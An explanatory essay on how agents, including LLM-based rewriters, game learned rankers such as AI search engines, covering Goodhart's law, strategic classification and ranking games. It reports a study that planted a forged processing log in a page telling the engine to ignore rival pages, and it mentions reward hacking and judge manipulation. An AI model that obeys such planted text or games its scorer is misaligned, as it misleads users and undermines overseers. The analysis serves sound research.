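# How strategic agents game learned ranking systems, and what this shows about AI systems that optimise against one another

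## What does it mean to game a learned ranking system?

A learned ranking system orders items or people by a score, which it computes with a rule learned from data rather than written by hand. Examples include web search, video recommendations, software that sorts job applications, and some leaderboards that compare AI models. The people and firms being ranked usually have some idea of what scores well, and they adapt to it. Computer scientists study this adaptation as strategic classification and performative prediction. Increasingly, language models or people using them do the adapting.

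In AI search, for example, the engine retrieves a handful of web pages for a question, and a language model writes an answer from them, with citations. Publishers want the answer to draw on their own pages. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. Its prompt tells a language model to act as the page's owner and rewrite the page so that the engine is more likely to quote and cite it. The prompt also includes rules about what the engine tends to cite, which no search company disclosed. To find these rules, Wu and colleagues ran thousands of queries and, for each one, picked the two pages whose shares of the answer differed most. They had a language model explain each difference, then merged the explanations into short instructions: put the conclusion first, cite authoritative sources, cover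 every sub-topic, and keep a neutral tone.

The test measured a page's share of an answer by counting the words in sentences that cited the page, with more weight on early sentences. Each answer drew on five pages, so the average share was about a fifth. On one set of research questions, rewriting a page raised its share from 20.2% to 43.8%.

The engine here is the *ranker*, a model fitted to data that orders items or people by a score. It assigns shares of an answer instead of numbered places, which makes little difference to a publisher. The *target* is what the designer wants the score to track, presumably whether readers get correct and useful answers. Usefulness is hard to measure directly, so the engine scores text on features that correlated with usefulness in its training data. That score is the *proxy*. The publisher is the *agent*, the term for any person, firm or AI system that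 appears in the ranking and can change the ranker's input.

A change is *gaming* if it raises the score without raising the target, and *improvement* if it raises the score by raising the target. One page in the test offered students topics for five-minute speeches on euthanasia. Its opening paragraph contained a spelling mistake and little information. The rewritten paragraph defines euthanasia and gives the arguments for and against it, which helps readers who want to understand the debate. But it no longer mentions speech topics, so it is less useful to students looking for one.

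Wu and colleagues also graded the engine's answers. With a Gemini model as the engine, the answers covered 42.4% of the key points in the reference answers, up from 40.3%, and scored a little higher for clarity. But with a Claude model, the score for correct citations fell from 96.5% to 85.0%. The grader was itself a language model, so these scores are also only a proxy for answer quality.

Other edits are easier to classify. Wu and colleagues also inserted a forged processing log into the page, saying that the other four pages were unverified drafts and that the engine must ignore them. The page's share rose to 31.2% and the answers got slightly worse, so this edit is clearly gaming. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, proposes four tests for an honest edit: the facts and their qualifications stay true, readers can verify the evidence,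 the page contains no hidden commands to the model, and it discloses its commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly. The forged log clearly fails, but the tests are less help with an edit described in *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). There, the publisher repeats a passage of evidence already on the page to make it more prominent, which keeps every fact true without giving the reader anything new.

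A more general criterion is causal. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, separates features that change a person's real qualifications from features that merely accompany them. A student who studies more becomes a better candidate, but one who switches schools to get a higher class rank does not. It can be hard to tell which kind a feature is, for example whether rewarding punctuality makes staff more productive. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that anyone who succeeds in rewarding improvement has solved a non-trivial problem of causal inference. Most rankers have only correlations in past data, which do not establish whether changing a feature would improve a person's qualifications.

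### Four ways a score loses its target

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example. The number of books in the parents' home predicts a child's success at school, so an admissions office that fitted a model to past records would find the number useful. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy many that nobody will read. The correlation in the records was real, but the records covered only families who had no reason to buy books for an admissions office.

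This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms.

*Regressional* failure can occur even when nobody reacts to the score. Suppose a page's score equals its quality plus random noise. The top-ranked page probably has both high quality and lucky noise, so its quality is predictably lower than its score. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a page that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points above average in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, when height is only part of what makes a good player. Selecting by score still helps, but less than the scores suggest,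 and a designer who knows the amount of noise can correct for it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

*Extremal* failure comes from going outside the range where the ranker's rule held. Suppose that pages in a search engine's training data had between zero and a dozen statistics, and that those with more were better informed. A page with three hundred is far outside that range, but a rule that extrapolates the pattern will still rank it first. The rule may have been a simplification that worked well enough for ordinary pages, or the relationship between statistics and quality may change at the extreme. This failure is harder to foresee than one caused by noise, because the rule can stop working suddenly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in reward models, the learned scorers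 that developers use to train language models.

In *causal* failure, the designer breaks the link between a measure and the goal by intervening on the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a suitable example of such a link, in which long answers may tend to be good because informative answers tend to be both long and good. If a help forum noticed this correlation in its rankings and imposed a minimum length, answers would get longer but no more informative. This can happen without anyone having bad intentions or misreading the original correlation, which was real. The mistake is acting on length when it was the information that made the answers good.

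*Adversarial* failure requires another party with goals of its own, as in the examples of the attic full of books and the forged log. In the version closest to ranking, the designer's reward gives the agent a reason to raise the score, and the agent then looks for a cause of the score that was constant or unobserved in the data the designer studied. Hardly any ordinary web page contains a forged processing log, so an engine's past data give little basis for discounting one. An adversarial agent can work through any of the other mechanisms, for instance by pushing a feature to an extreme, but unlike random noise it keeps trying until it finds a weak point. The 2022 work on reward models excluded this kind of failure because it considered the models in its experiments too weak for adversarial strategies. By 2026, Wang and colleagues could list manipulation of the judge among the typical patterns.

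The four often occur together. Their joint result, when agents optimise a proxy and its link to the target weakens, is *Goodhart drift*.

### Who moves first

Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule, and the agent, knowing the rule, may then change its features at a cost. The agent picks its *best response*, the action that serves it best given the rule and what everyone else does. In the simplest case, this is the action with the largest gain in outcome after subtracting the cost of the change. The designer wants to classify agents as they were before any change, so this model treats every change as gaming. The designer also has *commitment*, which means that the rule stays fixed and the designer can choose it with the agents' response in mind.

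Agents seldom know the rule exactly, as Podimata points out, and designers often count on that. Hardt and colleagues doubted that rules would stay secret, because they leak and outsiders can infer them from outcomes. Wu and colleagues, for example, inferred a list of citation rules from an engine's answers.

After the agents have adapted, the designer usually retrains the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a deployed model changes the behaviour around it, and how the next version then learns from data on that changed behaviour. Once both sides keep adjusting, it is no longer obvious who leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the side that adjusts more slowly leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write their messages to get past that filter, and the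 designer leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to plan for how the filter will react to each message, so they lead. Ride-hailing drivers have planned around a pricing algorithm's reaction in a similar way, by logging off together, waiting for it to raise fares, and logging back on.

In one common set-up, the designer uses logistic regression, and agents can change their features but their true labels stay fixed. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do better in this set-up when the agents lead.

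An *equilibrium* is a state in which no party gains by changing its own action alone. Suppose a search engine ranks pages higher for having citations, so publishers pad their pages with them. The engine retrains and gives citations less weight, and publishers then pad somewhat less. These adjustments continue until the weight best fits the padded pages and publishers can't do better by padding more or less. Neither side then gains by changing what it does, even though publishers are wasting effort and citations have lost much of their value to the engine as a signal.

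The designer can escape this by committing to a rule that gives citations less credit than the data seem to justify. Publishers would pad less, citation counts would become more reliable, and the engine would do better overall. The designer would then be tempted to raise the credit again because the counts were more reliable, and the padding would return. The better outcome is therefore not an equilibrium in the sense just given, and it lasts only as long as the designer keeps to the rule. Game theorists call the leader's best rule, given that followers will respond to it, a Stackelberg equilibrium, and this is the solution that Hardt and colleagues look for.

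### What AI assistance may change

This theory applies even when the agent doesn't use AI, as when parents buy books. AI assistance may change how much effort or money an attempt takes, and therefore how many attempts an agent makes.

Wu and colleagues trained a second, smaller rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters. It brought the page's share to 38.5%, compared with 43.8% for the version that calls a large commercial model. The smaller rewriter costs about 0.7% as much and can run without a graphics processor.

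Each attempt takes little effort, so agents can search systematically for what works. *GEO* (2023), which named the practice generative engine optimisation, tested a short list of hand-written tricks and reported gains in visibility of up to 40%. Martinez traces that figure to added quotations, which raised a page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched combinations of 15 such instructions, each of which can be on or off, giving 32,768 possibilities. Its algorithm tries up to 50 combinations on a page and runs the engine five times on each, because answers vary, so tuning one page for one question can take 250 answers. The best single instruction raised the share from 20.0% to 23.4%, while a model trained on the results of the searches reached 32.6%. Search can also aim at more than rank. In *E-GEO* (2025), a language model improves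 a prompt for rewriting product descriptions. It is told how far the rewritten products climbed on several ranking engines and how often each engine flagged a description as questionable, and is instructed to seek larger climbs and fewer flags.

These gains may not carry over to a live engine. The figures for page shares all start from a page that is already among the five, and Martinez found no technique that had a stable effect across platforms and over time on whether an engine finds a page at all. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) adds that ChatGPT's candidate pages vary substantially from one run to the next, so a publisher learns little from a single answer, which also favours those who can make many attempts.

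It is unclear whether small websites or large firms will benefit more. A one-person website that could never have hired a specialist can use a small rewriter with public code. But a large firm can more easily afford to run an engine hundreds of times for every page and question. Cheap rewriting also makes honest improvement cheaper, since a muddled page can be made clear for almost nothing. The effect on a ranking therefore depends partly on whether gaming or improvement has become cheaper by more, which can't be worked out from the price of a rewrite.

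Manheim and Garrabrant expect Goodhart effects to matter more as more optimisation power goes into the proxy, and agents add to that power when they can make many attempts with little effort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. For most real rankers, nobody knows the distribution of these disagreements, and agents who search for them may change it. These results leave open whether a learned score keeps tracking its target when capable agents optimise it.

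## How do agents respond to a fixed scoring rule?

The simplest case is a rule that stays fixed while agents adapt to it. Hardt and colleagues analyse it for decisions with two outcomes, accept or reject. An agent's best response is the easiest change that gets it accepted, or no change if it already passes or if passing takes more effort than acceptance is worth.

A designer who knows this can set a higher threshold. Suppose an admissions office wants to admit children whose families own more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to every family. If the office asks for 100 books, every family with more than 50 will buy enough to qualify. If it asks for 150, families with more than 100 will buy any they lack, and families with fewer won't bother. The office then admits exactly the children it wanted, although many of the books were bought only to qualify.

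Hardt and colleagues prove that a raised bar of this kind is close to the best possible rule whenever costs are *separable*, meaning that the cost of a change equals a number that depends only on where the agent ends up, minus a number that depends only on where it started, or zero if the result is negative. Book prices fit this description. A family can swap novels for encyclopedias of the same total price at no cost, so a rule that prefers encyclopedias achieves nothing, and the office may as well set a minimum on total price. The designer then only has to find one number, which an algorithm can do quickly from labelled past cases, even when the target itself is too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn.

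The assumption about costs is strong. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it implies that between any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction is free. This is plausible for the number of books someone owns, since giving books away is free, but not for the style of a web page, since it takes work to make a formal page chatty or a chatty page formal. The algorithm can be extended to agents who choose the least costly of several separable methods, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of methods. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, getting reliably very close to the best rule is NP-hard, even if the designer knows everyone's correct label. No fast algorithm can therefore do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers the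 weaker goal of finding a locally optimal rule.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using assumptions about how hard each change would be for a spammer to make. The method beat a standard classifier after even a small amount of gaming, including when those assumptions were partly wrong.

### Why unequal gaming ability does the damage

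Raising the pass mark worked for the admissions office because every family faced the same prices and valued a place equally. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what happens when agents differ in how well they can game the score. Its model uses a continuous score instead of a pass mark, which makes it closer to ranking.

Suppose a search engine scores web pages but can't see their true quality, q, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across pages. The engine instead sees a feature x, such as how authoritative the text looks, which would equal q if owners had no reason to inflate it. Inflating x costs the owner (x − q)²/(2g), where g is the owner's gaming ability. Each further bit of inflation costs more than the last, and a higher g reduces the cost of any given amount.

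The engine gives the feature a weight w, so each unit an owner adds to x raises the score by w. The marginal cost of inflating x is (x − q)/g, and the owner stops when this equals w. The owner therefore inflates x by gw, from q to q + gw, and the score is w(q + gw) = wq + w²g.

The engine can work out the average inflation and subtract it from every score. Let k be the variance of gaming ability, and suppose that ability is unrelated to quality. The average squared gap between score and quality is then

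(1 − w)² + kw⁴.

The (1 − w)² term is the error from giving real quality too little credit, and the kw⁴ term is the error from rewarding some owners' gaming more than others'. The weight is raised to the fourth power in the gaming error because a higher weight makes owners inflate more and also makes each unit of inflation count for more in the score.

An engine trained on data from before any gaming would learn that x equals q and choose a weight of 1. With k = 1, this naive weight gives an error of 1, which is also the error from giving every page the same score. The best weight the engine can commit to is 0.590, with an error of 0.289.

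To see where these errors come from, suppose half the owners are novices with g = 1 and half are experts with g = 3, which makes the variance 1. At a weight of 1, novices inflate by 1 and experts by 3. The engine subtracts the average, 2, so novices' pages score 1 point too low and experts' pages 1 point too high. At a weight of 0.590, an expert's lead over a novice with an equally good page shrinks from 2 points to 0.7, but a page that is one point better than average now gets only 0.59 points of credit.

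If every owner instead had g = 2, the engine could keep the weight at 1. Everyone would inflate by 2, the engine would subtract 2, and each score would equal the page's quality. The owners would have wasted their effort, but the engine would have lost no information. Frankel and Kartik argue that optimisation by website owners damages real search rankings because some owners do more of it than others. They say gaming ability "muddles" the feature, since a high value may come from a good page or from an owner who is good at gaming.

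| Variance of gaming ability (k) | Error at the naive weight of 1 | Best committed weight | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.590 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.418 | 0.461 |

The best weight stays above zero however large k becomes, because a very small weight gives owners so little reason to inflate the feature that it stays informative. But the designer has to keep that weight, even though refitting to the less inflated pages would give a weight of about 0.74.

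In this model, the effect of AI assistance on rankings depends greatly on whether it multiplies or removes existing differences in gaming ability. If a writing tool doubles every owner's gaming ability, the variance of that ability quadruples, k rises from 1 to 4, and even the best rule becomes much less accurate. If the tool instead brings novices up to the experts' level, k falls to zero and the engine can recover quality exactly, even though there is more gaming than before.

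Some of these results assume that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. If owners of better pages tend to be better at gaming, the engine loses less. In the extreme case, familiar from signalling theory, agents differ only in quality and better ones always find it easier to raise the feature. The feature can then reveal quality completely. Gaming ability may also go with lower quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also skimp on their products. Some designers value gaming ability itself. A student who is good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses, and if the college cares enough about that, it may do better to raise the weight than to hold it back. The analysis also covers only rules that multiply the feature by a constant weight, and a more complicated rule might do better.

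*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) provides some direct evidence that people differ in gaming ability. The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as small-loan apps do. In some weeks the app paid people to change a single behaviour, such as sending more texts. Each cent offered per text led to about 25 more texts, while each cent offered per person called during working hours led to 0.5 more people being called. From these responses the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change, and for whom. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th.

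The researchers then built rules that allowed for these costs and compared them with standard ones. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned how the rule worked, the standard rules' predictive performance fell by 23% on average and the adjusted rules' by about 8%. Both sets of rules sometimes predicted poorly even before anyone gamed them, since phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. But the experiment shows that a designer can measure gaming costs in advance and build them into a scoring rule, which the theory mostly assumes.

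### When adapting is improvement

In the search engine example, nothing an owner does to x affects q, so every change is gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* applies the distinction between gaming and improvement to whole rules. A rule encourages improvement if agents' true quality is higher on average after they respond to it than before, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

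The paper's example is a software company that favours applicants with many open-source contributions. Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case the rule gives applicants a reason to improve. But people may instead contribute because they are already good engineers, and in that case extra contributions would teach them nothing.

The paper's proof that rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge depends on the same question. It assumes we have a method that always finds a rule that encourages improvement, or reports that none exists. If applicants can change only their contributions and we want a rule that raises skill, the method can find one only if contributing causes skill. Repeating this test for every linked pair of variables would reveal the direction of cause and effect in the whole system, which past data alone generally can't settle.

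A scoring rule can encourage improvement even if it scores none of the causes of quality. Suppose practice makes engineers more skilled, and skill raises their marks on a coding test. The mark is a result of skill, so changing the mark alone doesn't make anyone more skilled. But applicants who want a higher mark will practise if that is easier than the alternatives, such as memorising leaked answers.

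Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can make honest effort an agent's best choice. In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. A student who cared only about the test would cheat. But if the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. With these constant returns, studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

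If studying raises marks too slowly, no grading scheme that rewards higher marks can get the student to study. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, for example, the student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and use the other 20 minutes to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. They also prove that if some scheme that rewards higher marks can produce a given mix of effort, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

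Their other example is closer to ranking. A review site can rank restaurants by their ratings and by how many customers visit. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both its ratings and its visits. The search engine's defence was to give its feature less weight, but a site with several features can also balance their weights so that honest work is the best way to rank higher.

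The teacher again needs causal knowledge, this time of how an hour of each activity affects each mark. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two ways that researchers have tried to get it. A designer can vary the rule and observe how people's outcomes change, or can use past changes to a published rule as natural experiments. The work it cites on both methods covers only predicting quantities, not making yes-or-no decisions. Agents may not know these effects either. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the effort model to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule or what causes what. A student who doesn't realise that studying helps with both marks may cheat even under a scheme that makes studying the better choice.

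### What a higher bar costs honest agents

The admissions office that asked for 150 books sorted families perfectly, but families with between 100 and 150 had to buy books to get a place the office meant them to have. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the *social burden*. They define it as the least a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people, including those who would give up because the price is too high.

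"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" assumes that looking more qualified always takes more effort or money, and that looking less qualified takes none. It then proves that if a rule is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best if nobody gamed, it also puts a larger burden on qualified people. The rule that is most accurate under gaming, which Hardt and colleagues look for, puts the largest burden on them of all the rules a designer would sensibly consider.

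The burden can also fall unequally. If one group needs twice as much effort or money as another to make the same change, its burden is twice as large, and every rise in the cut-off widens the gap. A gap can open even when the same change is equally hard for everyone. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so they needed more extra points to reach any given cut-off. Milli and colleagues calculated that raising the cut-off widened the gap in burden between the two groups. They assumed that each extra point takes a fixed amount of effort or money, and the gap widened whatever that amount was. The scores were real, but nobody had measured how much effort or money people need to raise them.

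A designer doesn't have to choose the most accurate rule. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a disaster, where the people most in need may find it very hard to change the features an algorithm scores. With a low threshold, some of the aid will go to people who game the rule, but a high threshold will exclude people who need help, so Milli and colleagues recommend one in between.

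Not every defence adds to the burden. In the search engine example, an owner wastes gw²/2 of effort on inflation, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.590 cuts wasted effort by about 65% and makes the ranking more accurate. A lower weight reduces the reward for inflating, whereas a higher bar makes qualified people work harder for the same reward. However, lowering the weight also gives owners of excellent pages less credit for their quality, and a designer who has to accept or reject people may have no weight to lower.

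### Do people respond as the theory assumes?

The models so far assume that agents know the rule and respond to it perfectly. If people did this with a pass mark, everyone below it who found it worth the effort to reach it would stop exactly there, leaving a spike in scores at the mark and a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for such patterns in earlier studies and mostly didn't find them. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 is smooth around 620, a common cut-off for the best loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star.

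Smooth scores could also mean that few people were gaming, or that lenders used different cut-offs and looked at other information. New York's school exit exams are more informative, because marks there once bunched just above the pass mark as a result of teachers adjusting them during grading. After reforms largely stopped this, the bunching disappeared, although students still had a strong incentive to pass. Teachers knew the cut-off and could set marks exactly, which students could not do by studying. In the Kenyan experiment, people who saw the rule's weights mostly changed their phone use in the right direction, but by very different amounts. People who didn't see the weights often changed it in the wrong direction.

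Assuming perfect rationality prepares the designer for the most capable opponent, but Jagadeesan and colleagues show that it also makes acceptance harder for qualified people. They compare a wide range of assumptions about behaviour, under all of which people never put in more effort than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the bar is lowered. Of these, perfect rationality leads the designer to set the highest bar, and so imposes the largest social burden on qualified people. They propose instead that each person responds as if the bar were slightly higher or lower than it is. This assumption produces a smooth distribution of scores, as in real data, and leads the designer to set a lower bar.

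Other work uses psychology to model how people depart from rational behaviour. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model people who feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against personal expectations, and overestimate small chances. They find that a designer who expects rational agents can make two mistakes. In *over-defence*, the designer sets a stricter threshold to counter gaming that never happens. If families with 120 books decide that buying 30 more isn't worth the trouble, an office that asks for 150 will turn away children it wanted to admit. In *under-defence*, people change their features more than a rational agent would, perhaps because they fear rejection, and the rule doesn't protect against changes that large. They prove that either mistake lowers accuracy if enough people behave this way, so the designer still has to find out how many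 do.

This problem affects the search engine example less. The example has no pass mark, and Frankel and Kartik note that its formula for inflation can be read simply as a description of behaviour. The formula only requires that owners inflate more when the weight is higher, each at their own rate. Confusion or indifference can make those rates differ, just as skill does, and so add to k. Software that tries dozens of rewrites of a page and keeps the one that scores best probably comes closer than a person applying for a loan to the perfect response that the theory assumes. If so, the evidence from people may understate how precisely AI-assisted agents will meet a fixed rule.

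## What changes when agents compete for rank?

The admissions office in the last section could accept every family that met its threshold. A ranking has only one first place, so a publisher who takes it pushes someone else down. Agents may therefore all spend effort or money to raise their scores and end up in the same order as before.

Suppose publishers A and B have equally good pages. First place is worth 10 to either of them and second place is worth nothing. Padding a page puts it ahead of an unpadded one but subtracts 3 from its publisher's payoff. The engine breaks ties by tossing a coin. Each cell below gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

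| | B leaves its page alone | B pads its page |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves its page alone** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A pads its page** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain 2 by padding, whatever the other does, so both pad. Each still has an even chance of first place, but together they have spent 6. Both would prefer an agreement not to pad, but either could then gain by breaking it.

Padding is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5, half the prize. Suppose it used to cost 6, so neither publisher padded and each could expect 5. If an AI writing tool cuts the cost to 3, both will pad and each can expect only 2. The lower cost leaves both worse off, although they would recover most of the loss if it fell almost to zero. AI developers competing for the top of a leaderboard can face similar payoffs.

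### Effort that leaves the order unchanged

In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) analyse a very large number of applicants competing for places at one school, which admits a fixed share of them. An applicant's score is their skill multiplied by a function of their effort, with diminishing returns. The school announces the chance of admission at each rank, and applicants choose how hard to work. The school values higher scores, so this effort isn't gaming in the strict sense, but applicants benefit from a higher score only through a better chance of admission.

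In equilibrium, everyone has the same chance of admission as they would if nobody made any effort. A more skilled applicant needs less effort to reach any given score, so a score worth reaching for one applicant is worth reaching for everyone more skilled. Applicants above a cut-off work just hard enough that those below it wouldn't gain by overtaking them. Liu and colleagues compare this to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

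The school therefore doesn't have to correct its ranking for effort, whereas the office that counted books had to raise its threshold. But this result holds only if all applicants find effort equally hard and gain equally from it. In the search engine example, experts at gaming could outrank novices whose pages were equally good, so competition did change the order.

The school can reduce the pressure by holding a lottery among applicants above a lower cut-off. Liu and colleagues illustrate their model with places for a fifth of applicants, evenly spread skills, scores that grow with the square root of effort, and costs that grow with its square. Applying their formulas to three admission rules gives these results:

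| Admission rule | Share of the places' total value spent on effort | Average score of those admitted | Average score of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% get in | 65% | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Lottery among the top 40% | 39% | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Lottery among everyone | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the strict cut-off with a lottery among the top 40% helps applicants between the 60th and roughly the 91st percentile. Under the strict rule, they either had no chance or put in effort worth more than half the value of a place to secure one. The top 9% lose because they exchange a certain place for an even chance, and the effort they save doesn't make up for it. The school also loses because it admits people with lower scores. But the average score across all applicants rises, because people who had given up now have a reason to work.

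Liu and colleagues prove that a strict cut-off is best for the school among rules with a single cut-off, and that a lottery among everyone is best for applicants overall. With more tiers, some randomness can benefit the school too. A few applicants who are far more skilled than the rest can clear a single cut-off with little effort, but adding a higher tier with better odds of admission makes them compete with one another.

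The model can also include two groups with the same distribution of skill but different schooling, so that the same effort earns one group a higher score. Competition preserves this unfair advantage, so disadvantaged applicants need more skill to get in, and those who get in have to work harder than equally skilled applicants from the other group. A less strict cut-off narrows this gap in effort, and for many distributions of skill it also gives the disadvantaged group a larger share of the places.

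These results assume that applicants know the school's rule, can predict how everyone else will score, and choose exactly the right amount of effort. They also assume that the school keeps to the rule it announced.

### Ranking by relevance

Most ranking methods are based on the *probability ranking principle*, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. Under this principle, a search engine orders documents by the estimated probability that they are relevant to the query. This gives users the best results from a fixed collection of documents if users want the same things and the relevance of one document doesn't depend on the others. However, it doesn't account for how publishers will change their documents in response to the ranking.

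*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) models publishers who choose what to write about. They know how popular each topic is, and only first place brings them readers. The model also assumes that whatever satisfies readers benefits the publisher equally.

Suppose two-thirds of queries are about cooking and one-third about gardening, and two equally good publishers can each write about one topic. If both choose cooking, each comes first for half the cooking queries, which is a third of the total. Switching to gardening would also bring in a third, so neither gains by switching, and readers interested in gardening find nothing. If the publishers covered one topic each, they would satisfy every query, 1.5 times as many as in this equilibrium. The ratio between the best possible outcome and the worst equilibrium is called the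 *price of anarchy*. In this example, no other ranking function can guarantee a lower ratio.

Randomness can help when publishers differ in ability. Suppose the two topics are equally popular, and one publisher can write a cooking page of quality 1 or a gardening page of quality 0.99. A rival can write only about cooking, with quality 0.98. Under the probability ranking principle, the stronger publisher picks cooking and comes first, the rival's page goes unread, and there is again nothing on gardening. Readers get a total quality of 1, but they would get 1.97 if the stronger publisher wrote about gardening and the rival wrote about cooking.

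If the engine instead tosses a coin between pages of nearly equal quality, the stronger publisher expects only 0.5 from cooking, so it moves to gardening and both groups of readers get a good page. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that when publishers differ in quality, the price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2 under the probability ranking principle. With two publishers, a coin-tossing rule like this keeps it at or below 1.683.

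Pages that cover several topics raise a similar problem. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes a publisher whose page covers a common topic and a rare one. The page ranks poorly for the common topic, so the publisher deletes the rare material to focus the page. The page may then rank higher, but nobody can now find information on the rare topic. A search engine that sometimes ranked the broader page first would give the publisher a reason to keep it.

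### Why publishers may never settle

In these examples publishers reach an equilibrium, and that equilibrium harms users. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, prove that publishers in a model of this kind always reach an equilibrium under the probability ranking principle. Each publisher picks one topic from a finite list and has a fixed quality on each topic. Publishers take turns switching to any topic that makes them better off, even if it isn't the best one available.

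An author in that model who loses to a better page can't outrank it by editing and can only switch topics. In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) study publishers who can make edits of any size. Each publisher would prefer to keep its original page and loses more utility the further it moves from it. Publishers know the ranking rule and what users are looking for, and they value only first place.

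A simple version puts every page on a line from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match for the query. Two publishers both have their original page at 0. First place is worth 1, moving a page to position x costs 0.8x², and the engine puts the page nearest to 1 first. Competition can then go as follows:

1. Both pages start at 0, so each publisher has an even chance of first place and expects 0.5. One moves to 0.1, wins outright and gets 0.992.
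2. The other moves to 0.2, wins and gets 0.968. The two keep overtaking each other in small steps.
3. One of them reaches 1. The other could only tie by matching it, for an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it gives up and goes back to 0.
4. The winner no longer needs such a relevant page and retreats to just above 0. Its rival can now overtake it cheaply, and the race starts again.

Madmon and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in which each publisher sticks to one page, as long as the penalty for moving all the way to 1 is more than half the prize. If the penalty is less than half, both publishers can stay at 1, because sharing first place is then better than giving up. This is the same condition that led both publishers to pad their pages in the payoff table. Publishers might reach an equilibrium by choosing their pages at random, but Madmon and colleagues don't count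 that as stable, because the engine couldn't predict what would be available to users.

They also simulated pairs of publishers who started from random positions and took the best step available from a fixed list. Under the probability ranking principle, most runs cycled like the one above. Nearly all the others stopped immediately, because the trailing publisher couldn't overtake in a single step. In the cycles, users got better and better results while the publishers competed, then much worse ones when both retreated.

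### Rankings that let publishers settle

The cycle depends on a tiny edit being enough to win the whole prize. Madmon and colleagues study two ranking rules that remove this jump in reward by giving every page some chance of first place, with better odds for more relevant pages.

Under the *linear* rule, a page's chance of coming first is

1/n + a × (average distance of the other pages from the query − distance of this page),

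where n is the number of publishers and a is a positive number no larger than 1/n. Distance here means squared distance. In the example on the line, with a at its maximum of one half, each publisher does best at about 0.38, whatever the other does. Both move there once and stay.

The linear rule always leads to an equilibrium because the game it creates has a *potential*, a single quantity that rises by exactly as much as a publisher gains from any edit. The potential can't rise forever, so publishers eventually run out of edits worth making. Each publisher needs to know only its own original page and what users want, and each edit must leave it better off but needn't be the best one available.

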